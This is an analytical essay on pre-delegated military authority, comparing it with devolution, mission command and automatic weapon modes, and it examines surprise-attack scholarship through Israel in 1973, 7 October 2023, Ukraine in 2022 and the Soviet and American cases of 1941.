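# Pre-delegated authority in military crises: the historical record, surprise-attack scholarship and decisions at machine speed

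## What pre-delegation is and what it is meant to save

Pre-delegation means giving a named subordinate authority in advance to take defined actions in defined circumstances without a further order. Armed forces use it because an attack can arrive before anyone can reach the person entitled to order a response. Suppose an air-defence battery guards a port, and its radar picks up a low, fast object coming in from the sea, three minutes away. Only a general at an inland headquarters may order the battery to fire. Sending the report up, waiting for a decision and getting the order back takes two minutes, and the crew needs more than one minute to track the object, identify it and shoot it down. A government that foresees this can tell the major who commands the battery, in peacetime, what she may fire on without asking.

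Pre-delegation is an old practice. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, a 2017 chapter comparing nuclear with cyber command, Feaver and Geers point out that for centuries naval commanders sailed with orders setting out what their governments expected of them while no message could reach them. Better communications largely solved the problem of distance, but faster weapons later revived the practice as a way to deal with a shortage of time.

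### Arrangements that resemble it

In the port example, pre-delegation might be a written instruction allowing the major to fire on any aircraft that comes within 20 km of the harbour below 100 metres, is heading for the quays and does not answer on the emergency frequency. She need not call the general first, even though he is alive, awake and reachable by telephone.

Devolution passes command to a successor when the person in charge can no longer exercise it. If a missile destroys a general's headquarters, his deputy at another site takes over his whole command, including the power to decide what a battery may shoot at. *The Finger on the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais 2019), a survey of launch authority in the nine nuclear-armed states, treats devolution and pre-delegation as separate questions. The distinction is less clear when an instruction allows a commander to act only after she has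 lost contact with her superiors, but even then she receives only the power listed in the instruction, not her superior's office. Feaver and Geers think the difference matters a good deal for an American president, because devolution down the military hierarchy could leave several people each believing they are in charge as communications return. Under pre-delegation, legal authority stays with the elected leader, who can take back control once contact is restored.

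A scripted operation leaves the executing unit hardly any discretion. The general's staff might spend a year choosing the targets, weapons and timing of a raid on an enemy airfield, which the aircrews then fly as written. RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*, a 2026 commentary by Burak Oktenli that contrasts two US operations against Iran, distinguishes this kind of strike from pre-delegation in the strict sense. It adds that in both, the deliberate human judgement comes before the operation rather than during it. A script suits the side that picks the time and the target. The major at the port knows neither in advance, so her superiors can give her conditions for acting but no timetable.

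Mission command is a style of leadership in which the superior states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates. The general orders the major to keep the port open for a week, and the major decides where to put her launchers and how to rotate her crews. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* describes this as "centralized intent and decentralized execution". *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to the Prussian reforms of the nineteenth century, when distances and speeds grew too great for one commander to direct a battle. It contrasts this style with detailed command, in which the superior also prescribes the method. The article objects to the looser formula "centralised planning and decentralised execution" because subordinates carry out the plan in any army, and it argues that only the intent should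 stay at the top. NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022, but how far it follows that philosophy is open to doubt. *Multinational Mission Command* (2025), a study based on 33 interviews with senior NATO leaders, examines the gap between the written doctrine and what forces do.

Pre-delegation is distinct from mission command, though both leave choices to the person on the spot. An officer with complete freedom over how to defend a port may still need permission to fire the first shot, and a rigidly centralised army can pre-delegate one narrow power while trusting its officers with little else. Conventional pre-delegation is mostly set out in the rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when and how a force may use its weapons.

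Finally, an automatic weapon mode delegates individual engagements to a machine. At dusk the major switches the battery to a setting in which its computer launches interceptors at any object approaching the harbour at low altitude and faster than 200 metres a second, while a sergeant stands by to switch it off. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts supervised systems of this kind from its senior review when they select and engage materiel targets (equipment, not people) in local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or request further input. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while an update of the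 directive was pending, says that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower categories too.

With an automatic mode, a person makes the choice when switching it on. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, the accountable human judgement for autonomous weapons in general is the decision to authorise force, made before anyone deploys the weapon. The general could also combine the two arrangements by authorising the major in advance to switch to automatic if more than two missiles approach at once.

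### The response chain

A response to an attack has six steps. A sensor registers something (detection), and someone works out what it is (identification) and tells whoever holds the authority to respond (report). That person decides what to do (decision) and tells the crew (order), who carry it out (action). Pre-delegation is meant mainly to save the time spent on the report and the order. Many armies use a shorter model, the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the US Air Force colonel John Boyd. It has no separate steps for the report and the order because Boyd devised it to explain air combat, where the pilot who sees the enemy also decides and shoots.

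The time budget below, in seconds, illustrates this with invented figures. If the object off the port flies at 250 metres a second and the radar detects it 45 km away, there are 180 seconds before impact.

| Step | General decides | Major decides under pre-delegation | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Identification | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Report | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| Decision | 60 | 20 | 1 |
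| Order | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| Action | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 220 | 125 | 65 |

If the general decides, the missile hits the port 40 seconds before the interceptor could have met it, whereas the major would have 55 seconds to spare. She saves 55 seconds on messages and 40 on the decision itself. She decides faster because she only has to judge whether the object meets the conditions in her instructions, while the general has to weigh whether to fire at all. Whoever drafted her instructions weighed that question months earlier, and presumably spent more than 60 seconds on it.

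Detection, identification and action take just as long with pre-delegation as without it. Decision time is the time left to make a choice after allowing for detection, identification, the passing of messages and the weapon's flight. The general has 20 seconds for a choice that takes him 60, while the major has 75 seconds for one that takes her 20.

If the missile flew twice as fast, it would arrive in 90 seconds. The major would be 35 seconds too slow, and she would be too slow even if she decided instantly, because detection, identification and action alone take 100 seconds. Of the three arrangements, only the automatic mode would still work, largely because it cuts identification from 40 seconds to three. Feaver and Geers make a similar point about attacks on computer networks, which often do their damage before a commander can collect any evidence. They suggest that the counterpart of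 nuclear pre-delegation for such attacks may be an "automated authority to respond", which they expect leaders to grant readily as long as the response is defensive.

All of this assumes tactical warning, which is evidence that an attack has begun or is about to begin. Strategic warning is evidence that an opponent may attack in the coming days or weeks, which gives a government much more time. Sending messages takes up almost none of that time, but the government can lose nearly all of it deciding what to do. In *Surprise Attack*, Richard Betts (1982) argued from mid-twentieth-century wars that surprise succeeds because political leaders disbelieve the warnings they get. In *Missile Defense*, Stephan Frühling and Svenja Sinjen (2010) studied a much faster threat, examining how NATO should defend itself against ballistic missiles. The summary in the NATO Defense College's *New Research Division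 Publication* (2010) lists first their advice that the allies treat the protection of territory and population as an essential mission.

### Two errors

Any arrangement for responding to an attack can fail because the response comes too late or because no attack was happening. When the response is to open fire, the second error is called a false engagement. With the same sensors and crew, measures that reduce one error tend to increase the other. A crew ordered to wait until it is certain will sometimes fire too late to save the port, but if it is ordered to fire on suspicion, it will sometimes shoot down a fishing company's spotter plane.

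Pre-delegation can save time without making false engagements more likely. The major has 55 seconds left and could use them for a second look, which the general's procedure left no time for. But she loses the check that came with reporting first. The general's staff may know that a friendly patrol aircraft with a broken transponder is flying home along the same line, and if she reports only after firing, she will learn this too late. Whether delegation makes mistakes more likely therefore depends heavily on who has better information. Feaver and Geers quote a retired US Air Force general, Dave Deptula, who would give engagement authority to "the people who are closest to the problem" and can observe what is going on. This is good advice where those people also see the most, but it is much weaker for a battery with one radar under a headquarters that combines data from twenty.

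In writing on nuclear weapons, a closely related trade-off is called the always/never dilemma, a term that Lewis and Tertrais take from Feaver's earlier work. "Always" means a guarantee that a launch will happen if the leader orders it, and "never" a guarantee that no launch will happen otherwise. These guarantees don't correspond exactly to the two errors, since "never" also covers accidents and disobedience, which can occur without anyone misreading the radar. Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons more tightly than any others, and note that some measures taken to meet it make the original dilemma worse.

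### Three kinds of authority

How far to lean towards one error or the other depends on how likely each is and how much harm it would do, and a short inequality can express this comparison. The harm differs so much between alerting a force, firing a conventional weapon and firing a nuclear one that a general verdict on pre-delegation would mean very little.

Readiness authority is the power to alert, disperse, man or move forces, short of using force. If the major calls out her crews for nothing, she loses fuel and a night's sleep but can send them back to bed. If she fails to call them out before a real attack, she may lose the battery before it can disperse. That comparison favours acting early, as long as the opponent does not mistake the alert for preparation to attack. An opponent who watches launchers leave their barracks cannot be sure that the move is defensive. NATO doctrine allows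 for this risk, because its rules of engagement also regulate behaviour that others may see as provocative, in peacetime as well as in war.

Engagement authority is the power to order fire on a particular target. A late response can lead to the loss of a ship or a port and the people in it. A false engagement can kill a planeload of passengers or an ally's pilots, and may start the fighting that the battery was there to deter. The government can apologise and pay compensation, but it cannot reverse the strike. Since the losses from either error can be of similar size, whether to pre-delegate this authority depends on local facts such as the density of civil air traffic, the value of what the battery protects and the likelihood of an attack that week.

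Both risks are most severe with nuclear weapons. A leader who waits may lose the weapons, or the means of ordering their use, while a launch against an attack that was not happening could begin a nuclear war. A mistaken launch is the greater danger for a state with some forces able to survive a first strike, because it can retaliate late but cannot undo a launch. Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles, than for offensive ones. A defensive missile is useful only for a very short time, and an American one would have exploded mainly over the United States and Canada, whereas an offensive weapon would land on enemy territory and press the enemy to escalate. The prospect of explosions over Canada shows why allies took an interest in pre-delegation.

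With nuclear weapons, the authority to launch is also separate from the ability to do so. Lewis and Tertrais observe that in most nuclear-armed states, if not all, the people with legal authority to order a launch rank far above those physically able to carry it out. Codes, locks and two-person rules are meant to prevent a launch without a valid order. For conventional weapons, a signed instruction is usually enough to delegate authority, because the crew can already fire. A nuclear commander who is to act when all contact has failed needs everything required to issue a valid launch order. Feaver and Geers conclude that such a commander would therefore also be able to make an unauthorised order look genuine to everyone further down the chain.

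States differ in how they delegate the ability to use nuclear weapons. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* calls a command system assertive if it fails safe, meaning nothing launches without word from the centre, and delegative if it fails deadly, meaning those holding the weapons can use them if the leadership is dead or cut off. In a 2020 paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, the political scientist Vipin Narang argues that this two-way division has misled analysts. Every nuclear state cedes the ability to use its weapons at some point, he argues, so analysts should ask whether it does so in peacetime or early, midway or late in a conflict. The timing affects the risk of a mistaken launch. A state that hands over the ability in peacetime runs that risk every day, while one that waits until a war has begun runs it for the length of the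 war, when both real attacks and confusion about what the radar shows are more likely.

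## Why warned governments respond late: Betts on surprise attack

Pre-delegation saves minutes, but in most surprise attacks of the last century the victim had days or weeks of strategic warning and was still unready. Betts's explanation for this in *Surprise Attack* limits what delegation can be expected to achieve. Letting someone further down decide helps if governments respond late because messages travel slowly, but if they respond late because they do not believe the warning, it helps only when that person believes it sooner.

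### The argument

Betts defines surprise by whether the defender is ready, so a country can expect a war and still be surprised. In *Strategic Military Surprise/Surprise Attack*, a 1983 review of the book, O'Rourke writes that Betts attributes unreadiness to mistaken estimates of whether, when, where or how the enemy will strike. The political scientist Emilio Meneses, in another review of Betts, finds this pattern in the cases: in 1940 the French knew that Germany would attack but misjudged how, and in 1941 Soviet leaders misjudged when an attack would come and American leaders misjudged where.

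To have a defence ready in time, a government has to collect evidence of the enemy's preparations, and its analysts have to read that evidence correctly. Leaders then have to believe the analysts and order a response, and the forces have to complete it before the attack. Betts puts most of the blame for failure on political leaders, whereas inquiries after a disaster tend to concentrate on the spies and analysts. The attackers in his cases could almost never hide all the evidence, but political leaders disbelieved it or, in the words that O'Rourke quotes, failed to react "with sufficient dispatch".

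Leaders who believe a warning can still act too late. If they order a mobilisation but the troops need more time than remains, the country suffers most of the effects of surprise anyway. On this view, surprise comes in degrees. A response that begins twelve hours before the attack is worth more than one that begins two hours before, even if neither leaves enough time to prepare fully.

A surprise attack temporarily shifts the balance of forces in the attacker's favor. Peacetime planners compare armies as though both sides would be in the field, but the comparison means little if one side's aircraft are parked in rows and its divisions are in barracks. Strength therefore offers less protection than it seems to. Meneses notes in his summary of Betts that surprise usually comes when the victim thinks it is deterring the attacker. A government confident of winning finds it hard to imagine why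 anyone would attack it, so it reads the signs as a bluff or an exercise.

The emphasis on politicians does not easily explain the American failure to respond to warnings of Chinese intervention in Korea. In the autumn of 1950 the United States picked up many signals that China would intervene. According to War on the Rocks, General Douglas MacArthur and his staff considered intervention possible but irrational, and refused to act even while it was happening. MacArthur commanded the whole theatre and had unusually wide freedom of action, so he did not need more authority to respond.

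### Reasons for waiting

Some leaders fear that preparing for an attack will bring it on. Stalin in 1941 is the standard example. *Mobilization Responses to Warning* (Mason 1983), a study by a US Army officer, describes how Stalin refused to call up the reserves or fully man the border fortifications in case Germany took either step as a provocation.

The fear that an alert will provoke the other side is sometimes reasonable. In November 1983 Soviet forces raised their readiness in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise, and Leonard Perroots, the chief intelligence officer of the US Air Forces in Europe, advised against a precautionary alert. A later CIA memorandum records his complaint that agencies in Washington had relevant information that never reached his command. The exercise ended and the tension passed. Had Perroots known everything Washington knew, he might have recommended the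 alert, and Soviet officers who already suspected an attack disguised as an exercise would have seen American aircraft preparing. This is speculation, but his advice, given with less information than Washington had, may have been the safer choice.

False alarms also wear people down. O'Rourke reports that between June 1949 and June 1950, MacArthur's command warned Washington over 1,200 times that North Korea might attack, an average of more than three warnings a day. Even if the last warning was excellent, a reader in Washington had little way to tell it from the others. An opponent can also cause this fatigue on purpose. As Meneses points out in explaining Betts, even a partial mobilisation is expensive for the defender, while the attacker can call off the attack and come back as often as he likes. If the defender mobilises and no attack comes, no one can prove that the mobilisation prevented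 one, so the official who ordered it loses credibility even if it worked.

Governments also delay because they want to be sure. In his foreword to a study of Pearl Harbor, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote of people's inability to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", which he thought was usually too late (quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Certainty tends to come late because of the order in which armies prepare. CIA's *Strategic Warning* explains that an attacker can almost never conceal the movement of large forces towards a border, but can often conceal the last moves into position by travelling at night and keeping off the radio. The early signs are therefore easy to see but could be explained by an exercise, while clearer signs of an attack appear, if at all, when hardly any time remains to alert or move the defender's own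 troops.

Mason goes further and argues that all warning is ambiguous. A satellite can show that tanks have moved, but the defender needs to know what the enemy intends to do with them. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a planning session at which American officers tried to agree on what would count as unambiguous warning. They argued for more than 90 minutes and disagreed more at the end than at the start. If an army needs two days to mobilise and its leaders wait for proof that will arrive half a day before the attack, it will mobilise too late.

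### Israel in 1973

Israel in 1973 was in roughly this position. Reservists made up most of its army, and its plans assumed 48 hours of clear notice to call them up and get them to the front. Until they arrived, the air force and a small regular force had to hold the Sinai peninsula against Egypt and the Golan Heights against Syria. Israel had captured both in 1967.

Israel's intelligence officers had enough information, but they interpreted it using an assumption known as "the Concept", which Copple describes as an informal checklist. They assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft that could strike deep into Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from doing the same to Egypt. Major General Eli Zeira, the director of military intelligence, therefore watched the Egyptian airfields and thought an attack impossible before the winter. But Egypt had by then given up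 the plan he was watching for, and its army would cross the Suez Canal without first trying to destroy the Israeli air force on the ground.

The table sets out the sequence and what held up the Israeli response at each point. Clock times are approximate.

| 1973 | Events | Source of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| April to August | Reports point to an Egyptian attack in May. The chief of staff raises readiness, and no attack comes. | None, but the episode makes later warnings less credible |
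| Late September | Egypt calls up reservists for its yearly exercise by the canal. Syria masses armour. | Belief, shared by officers and ministers |
| 1–3 October | A lieutenant writes that the exercise may hide preparations for war. His superior does not pass the paper on. | Belief, among officers |
| 4 October | Egypt releases some reservists. Soviet families begin leaving Egypt and Syria. | Belief, helped by deception |
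| 5 October | The chief of staff puts regular forces on full alert but does not ask for the reserves. | Belief, shared by the chief of staff |
| 6 October, 04:30 | The chief of staff learns from a secret source that war will begin that evening. | None |
| 6 October, 06:00 to 09:20 | He asks for full mobilisation and an air strike on Syria. The prime minister grants a large call-up and refuses the strike. | Authority, for the call-up |
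| 6 October, 14:00 | Egypt and Syria attack. | Tanks in Sinai are still waiting for a planned move at 16:00 |

During the spring alert, Zeira called war very unlikely. Lieutenant General David Elazar, the chief of staff, disagreed and raised the army's readiness, forming new units and bringing equipment forward at a cost of millions of dollars. Egypt did not attack that May, and historians still argue over whether President Anwar Sadat postponed an attack or never intended one. The alert affected both men's reputations because in Israel at the time it looked as though Zeira had been right. When similar signs returned in the autumn, Elazar was more inclined to accept Zeira's judgement.

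Egypt had spent years making such signs look normal. Its yearly exercises near the canal, which Copple traces back to the late 1960s, led Israeli analysts to expect troop surges that came to nothing. About a week before the war, Egypt announced that it was mobilising four divisions of reservists for the exercise, then publicly announced that it had released 20,000 of them. Egyptian planners created the contrary evidence they needed to keep Israel from calling up its reserves two days in advance, and they did not need complete surprise.

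On Friday 5 October, with more infantry and ammunition moving towards the canal, Elazar cancelled leave and put the regular forces on their highest alert, which he had the authority to do. He waited for clearer signs before requesting the reserves. The ministers available on the eve of Yom Kippur also agreed that the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, could order a call-up over the holiday without assembling the cabinet. This came close to pre-delegated readiness authority, but neither used it that day because neither thought war was imminent.

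The next morning, procedure did delay the call-up. Elazar wanted to mobilise everyone, Dayan wanted a much smaller call-up, and they took the disagreement to Meir, who settled it at about 09:20. If Elazar had held a standing power to call up the reserves on a warning of that quality, he might have given the order almost five hours sooner. Those hours mattered on the Golan, where the first reservists went into action during the night and the defenders only just held on. But they were only about a tenth of the 48 hours in the plan. A call-up on Friday morning would have gained roughly a day, but giving Elazar the authority would not have produced one, because he did not want a call-up then.

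Elazar proposed bombing Syria before it attacked, and Meir refused because she expected to need American help and doubted that it would come if Israel had fired first. She decided quickly, and a prime minister is better placed than a general to judge whether such help would come. It is hard to imagine any government delegating this decision, since the officer who held the power would have been deciding which side started the war.

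By early afternoon around 450 Israelis, many of them reservists on routine duty, were holding the forts along the canal, with fewer than 300 tanks behind them in all of Sinai. On the Golan about 180 tanks faced some 1,400. Major General Shmuel Gonen, who commanded the southern front, had a prepared plan for moving his tanks up to the canal. Although he needed no one's permission to carry it out, he ordered the move for no earlier than 16:00, partly to avoid alarming the Egyptians. He expected them to attack at 18:00, but they attacked at 14:00.

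Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Gonen's own command, read the evidence correctly, but his paper went no further. O'Rourke observes that before most surprise attacks, some junior official close to the incoming reports had understood them properly. That is a weak reason to move decisions down the hierarchy, because no state is going to let a lieutenant mobilise its reserves. Nor should it, since in a large intelligence service some lieutenant is probably predicting war in any given month. In 1973, the officers senior enough to hold such a power were men like Elazar and Gonen.

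### Signals, noise and better intelligence

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), for which Schelling wrote the foreword, founded this field of research. She located the difficulty earlier in the process than Betts does. In her usage, a signal is evidence that points to what the enemy will actually do, and noise is the mass of irrelevant or contradictory evidence around it. After an attack, the signals are easy to pick out because the attack has revealed which reports mattered. Beforehand, they are scattered among the noise, often in different offices. Egypt deliberately created such noise with its announcement about its reservists.

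Wohlstetter's account and Betts's have different consequences for delegation. If noise is the main problem, moving the decision down to a commander who sees only one or two sources could make matters worse. Perroots was in a similar position when he had to advise without knowing what Washington knew. If the problem is disbelief, the best person to decide is whoever is least committed to the prevailing view, who could be at any level of the hierarchy. The two accounts overlap, however. Wohlstetter later wrote, in another line reproduced by SKMurphy, that "the problem of warning is inseparable from the problem of decision".

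Other scholars have more faith in intelligence. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the battle of Midway six months later, when American codebreakers had worked out the Japanese plan and the US Navy was waiting. He argued that leaders do respond when the intelligence is very good, and that in 1941 it had not been. The comparison has an obvious weakness. By June 1942 the two countries were already at war, so nobody had to be persuaded that Japan would dare to attack, and American preparations could no longer provoke a war. Betts took issue with the book in a review essay, *Surprise, Scholasticism, and Strategy* (1989).

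Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) gives intelligence a more limited role, finding that warning prevents attacks when it is specific about the threat and reaches leaders already disposed to listen. In 1973, Israel had specific warning for about the last ten hours before the attack. Elazar and Meir did then act, which fits Dahl's argument, but the case also suggests that specific warning can come too late for an army that needs two days' notice.

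A more modest hope is that governments can organise themselves to doubt their own assumptions. Klaus Knorr, co-editor of the other book that O'Rourke reviewed, wanted institutional practices that would continually challenge preconceptions. Betts was more pessimistic. He thought preconceptions were intellectual or cultural and would persist however a government was organised. Israel's experience is a rough test of the two views. After the failure of 1973, the Agranat Commission recommended reforms to bring more dissent into intelligence analysis, and Copple finds the same institutional faults fifty years later. In *Transformation and Strategic Surprise*, the strategist Colin Gray (2005) was similarly doubtful about American reforms. He thought reorganisation had marginal value and advised governments to concentrate on limiting the effects of surprise, over which they have more control.

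The evidence in this literature is skewed, however, because it consists mostly of failures. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) sums up the position derived from Betts in two propositions: accurate signals always exist before a major failure, and failures are inevitable. The first would be true even if leaders weighed warnings perfectly, because a large intelligence service collects signs of almost everything. Showing that leaders disbelieve good warnings too often would also require counting the bad warnings they rightly ignored and the attacks their alerts prevented. According to the introduction to a War Room podcast with Betts, thwarted attacks far outnumber successful ones but attract less attention.

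This does not refute Betts, because the histories document the disbelief in what leaders said and wrote at the time. But it means nobody can say how often disbelief leads to disaster. Ikani, in *Beyond the Binary*, would at least replace the usual verdict of success or failure with a scale that covers the analysis, the handling of the warning and the response of politicians. On that scale, Israel in 1973 would score badly for September and rather better for the morning of the attack.

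### Recommendations for NATO

Betts wrote his book largely for NATO, whose forces in West Germany faced a Warsaw Pact army that could choose when to attack. His 1981 article, "Surprise Attack: NATO's Political Vulnerability", described the alliance's weakness as political. NATO troops had to leave their barracks and take up positions near the border, and according to a NATO study that O'Rourke cites, they would need most of a week to reach full readiness after political leaders authorised mobilisation. The larger uncertainty was whether leaders would authorise it promptly. The alliance had never gone on full alert, member governments held the important decisions, and Betts thought it dangerous to assume that so diverse a coalition would mobilise quickly and together.

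The CIA's Cold War memorandum *Warning of War in Europe* predicted that warning would reach those capitals gradually. Each report would raise the estimated likelihood of war a little, and none would be conclusive. In one of Betts's scenarios for how an attacker might exploit such conditions, the Soviet Union stages a revolt in East Germany, sends reinforcements to suppress it, and keeps them moving west. Until they crossed the border, an allied government reluctant to mobilise could have explained the troop movements as a response to the revolt.

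Most of the remedies O'Rourke attributes to Betts shorten the time needed to act after an order, or reduce how much depends on the order. Betts wanted firing positions prepared in peacetime and terrain altered in advance to slow an attacker, so that troops could start fighting sooner from a standing start. He also wanted analysts to study Soviet military writing and exercises more ambitiously, for signs that an attack might differ from what NATO expected. He stressed that an alliance without surplus forces must be able to use the forces it has when it needs them.

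O'Rourke does not credit Betts with proposing pre-delegation. He credits Knorr with the closest proposal, which is to let lower levels make decisions in emergencies. It would therefore be wrong to cite Betts as an advocate of giving NATO commanders advance authority to alert or mobilise.

Betts's diagnosis suggests a partial case for pre-delegated authority, but also reasons for caution. Each government that must approve a step may disbelieve the warning, so letting a commander take minor steps on his own authority makes the alliance less dependent on its most sceptical member. But the commander may share the disbelief, as MacArthur did, or hold back for fear of provocation, as Gonen did. Mobilisation also takes civilians away from their work and tells the opponent that war may be near, so the power to order it is harder to delegate than the power to cancel leave. Prepared positions avoid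 these objections because they are in place whether or not anyone believes the warning.

Mason proposed a middle course for the United States. Officials would draft emergency legislation in peacetime for Congress to pass at very short notice, and leaders would rehearse their decisions in simulated crises. The same people would keep the authority to decide, but they would have less to work out when a crisis came. A recent Belfer Center report on possible attacks in the Baltic region raises the same problem, arguing that Europe's defence will depend partly on streamlining political decisions.

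### 7 October 2023 and Ukraine

On 7 October 2023 about 4,000 raiders from the Palestinian organisation Hamas broke through from Gaza into Israel in some 30 places, killed about 1,200 people and took over 250 hostages. In one respect the failure closely followed Betts's pattern, since Israel had been warned. Wirtz (2024) reports in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise* that Israeli intelligence had a copy of the Hamas attack plan, code-named Jericho Wall, at least a year beforehand. In July 2023 an analyst warned that Hamas was training for parts of it. Soldiers who monitored the border fence kept reporting that Hamas was rehearsing how to breach it.

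Officers and officials accepted that the plan existed but doubted that Hamas could carry it out. Wirtz explains this with what he calls Handel's risk paradox, after the scholar Michael Handel. The riskier an operation looks, the less likely the victim thinks it is, which makes it less risky for the attacker. Israeli analysts pictured Hamas fighting its way through an alert army, a fight it would certainly have lost, and did not consider that it might meet no army at all. Hamas encouraged the error by saying, on lines it knew Israel was tapping, that it had decided against renewed fighting. On the day of the attack, the border units were at half strength because of a holiday, and Israel apparently had no plan for responding to a large surprise attack from Gaza.

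The case requires a change to Betts's thesis, which blames political leaders. Wirtz could not establish whether the plan had circulated among civilian officials, and the officers who received the reports dismissed them on their own judgment. The night before the attack, senior commanders, including the chief of staff, discussed unusual signs from Gaza by telephone and left the border forces largely as they were. The prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has said that nobody woke him before the attack. The commanders already had the authority to wake the garrison and send it to its posts, so giving them more would have changed nothing. A standing rule that kept the posts fully manned through holidays might have saved many lives, even if nobody took the Jericho Wall plan seriously.

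Later work has added to Betts's explanation more than it has revised it. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) lists reasons why decision makers are surprised even after a warning. Most would be familiar to Betts, such as thinking the event improbable or finding that the warning does not suit their agenda. The list also includes warnings that come too early. That fits Jericho Wall, which Israel had held for so long that it no longer stood out.

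Copple concludes that military plans should stop relying on unambiguous warning and instead respond to ambiguous signs, judged by the opponent's posture and readiness to start a war. This is sensible, but it brings back the difficulty of spring 1973. A country that responds to ambiguous signs will respond often, usually when no attack is coming, and its leaders will come to trust whoever advised against responding. The policy can last only if the country can repeat its usual response without too much expense or disruption.

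Ukraine in 2022 is a more encouraging example. American and British intelligence warned of the Russian invasion three months ahead, and on 19 February, five days before it began, field hospitals near the border were a sign that an attack was imminent. Copple recounts that leaders in Germany and France still did not believe Putin was serious. Ukraine's own government played down the danger in public and ordered general mobilisation only on the day of the invasion. But its commanders moved aircraft and air-defence units away from their known bases in the last days and hours, and many of them survived the first Russian strikes. An officer can order such a move when an attack seems only possible, and can bring the units back the following week if nothing has happened.

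## Authority to raise readiness: the cases of 1941

The authority to raise readiness seems the safest to delegate, because a mistaken alert is easy to reverse. Three attacks in 1941 are a hard test of that idea, because each time the defenders had some warning and most of their aircraft were still on the ground when the bombers came. Soviet army commanders near the German border had very little authority to act without Moscow, while the American commanders in Hawaii had all the authority they needed. In the Philippines, the air commander could alert and move his aircraft but needed permission to attack.

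### The Soviet army and navy, 21–22 June

On the night of 21 June the Soviet defence commissar, Semyon Timoshenko, and the chief of the general staff, Georgy Zhukov, told Stalin about a German deserter. The man, a sergeant major, had crossed the border a few hours earlier and said the invasion would begin in the morning. According to the historian Earl Ziemke, the two generals had brought a draft order for the forward troops to man their positions along the frontier. Stalin thought Germany might have sent the deserter to provoke such a deployment. He replaced the draft with a warning to be ready for "possible sudden blows" but to take no other measures without special orders.

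The final text gave commanders more to do than this suggests. In the version that the Russian news outlet RBC reproduced, they were to occupy the firing points on the border secretly during the night, disperse and camouflage their aircraft before dawn, and bring every unit to combat readiness without calling up reservists. But they were not to give in to any provocation that could cause "major complications". An officer whose airfield came under attack would have to decide whether this was a provocation or a war, and he would answer to Stalin if he guessed wrong.

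The order also travelled slowly. It left Moscow for the border districts at 00:30, according to a Russian chronology of that night. Each district then had to decode it and write a version for its own armies. The Presidential Library's *June (starting June 22)* lists the cipher telegram that the Western district sent to three of its armies. The Baltic district issued its version at 02:25, and *Execute not pardon*, an essay on a personal website, quotes its instruction to hold fire if the Germans staged provocations. German guns opened fire at 04:15 Moscow time (03:15 German time). The Baltic armies therefore had less than two hours to decode the telegram, pass it down through corps and divisions, and get men into position in the dark. Many Soviet units had not received the order when the shelling began.

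The Soviet navy had a quicker method, based on three numbered grades of readiness that its commissar, Admiral Nikolai Kuznetsov, had introduced. Grade 3 was the peacetime routine. At grade 2, ships took on fuel and ammunition and kept their crews close by. At grade 1, the crews went to action stations, ready to fight or sail at short notice. Ships had rehearsed the grades, so headquarters only had to send a number. Anatoly Lifshits, a former naval cadet interviewed by the oral-history project Centropa, contrasted this short signal with the long ciphers that the generals were writing. Lifshits traced the idea to Kuznetsov's time in Spain during the civil war, where Kuznetsov had seen the damage aircraft could do to a warship.

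The western fleets were already at grade 2 when Timoshenko and Zhukov told Kuznetsov, late on 21 June, that Germany might attack that night. Kuznetsov ordered grade 1 by telegram shortly before midnight and also telephoned the fleets in case the telegram was slow. The Baltic Fleet was therefore at its highest readiness before the army's directive had left Moscow. Unidentified aircraft approached the Black Sea Fleet's base at Sevastopol a little after 03:00. Although the fleet was at its top grade, its commander, Admiral Filipp Oktyabrsky, consulted Moscow before opening fire. He told Zhukov by telephone that the fleet was fully ready and proposed to fire, and Zhukov told him to act.

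By Soviet figures, the air forces lost about 1,200 aircraft on the first day, some 800 of them on the ground; German claims were higher. Lifshits overstated the contrast with the navy when he recalled that it lost no warships in the first days. On 23 June the Baltic Fleet lost a new destroyer, the *Gnevny*, in a minefield that the Germans had laid before the invasion, though no state of alert would have removed the mines.

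Kuznetsov's version is also open to question. He wrote his memoirs after two demotions, one under Stalin and one under Khrushchev, and they present the alert largely as the navy's achievement. The readiness grades and the decision to telephone were his, but he gave the final order only after Timoshenko and Zhukov had spoken to him, which means Stalin had by then allowed some kind of alert. The army's leaders also did not think the navy was fully prepared. The Presidential Library's *June (before June 22)* includes a directive they issued no later than June 1941 on correcting shortcomings in the fleets' plans for meeting an attack.

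The navy also faced a lighter attack that night. Germany sent most of its bombers against army airfields, and the few that reached Sevastopol dropped mines to trap the fleet in harbour. For the first weeks the Baltic naval war consisted mostly of minelaying, submarine attacks and air attacks on exposed ships, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. The heavy losses came in August, when every crew had been on a war footing for two months. The fleet lost 18 small warships and 42 merchantmen and troopships while evacuating Tallinn, most of them at night in a dense minefield. WW2 Today's *The Soviet Dunkirk* lists five of the nine destroyers among the losses.

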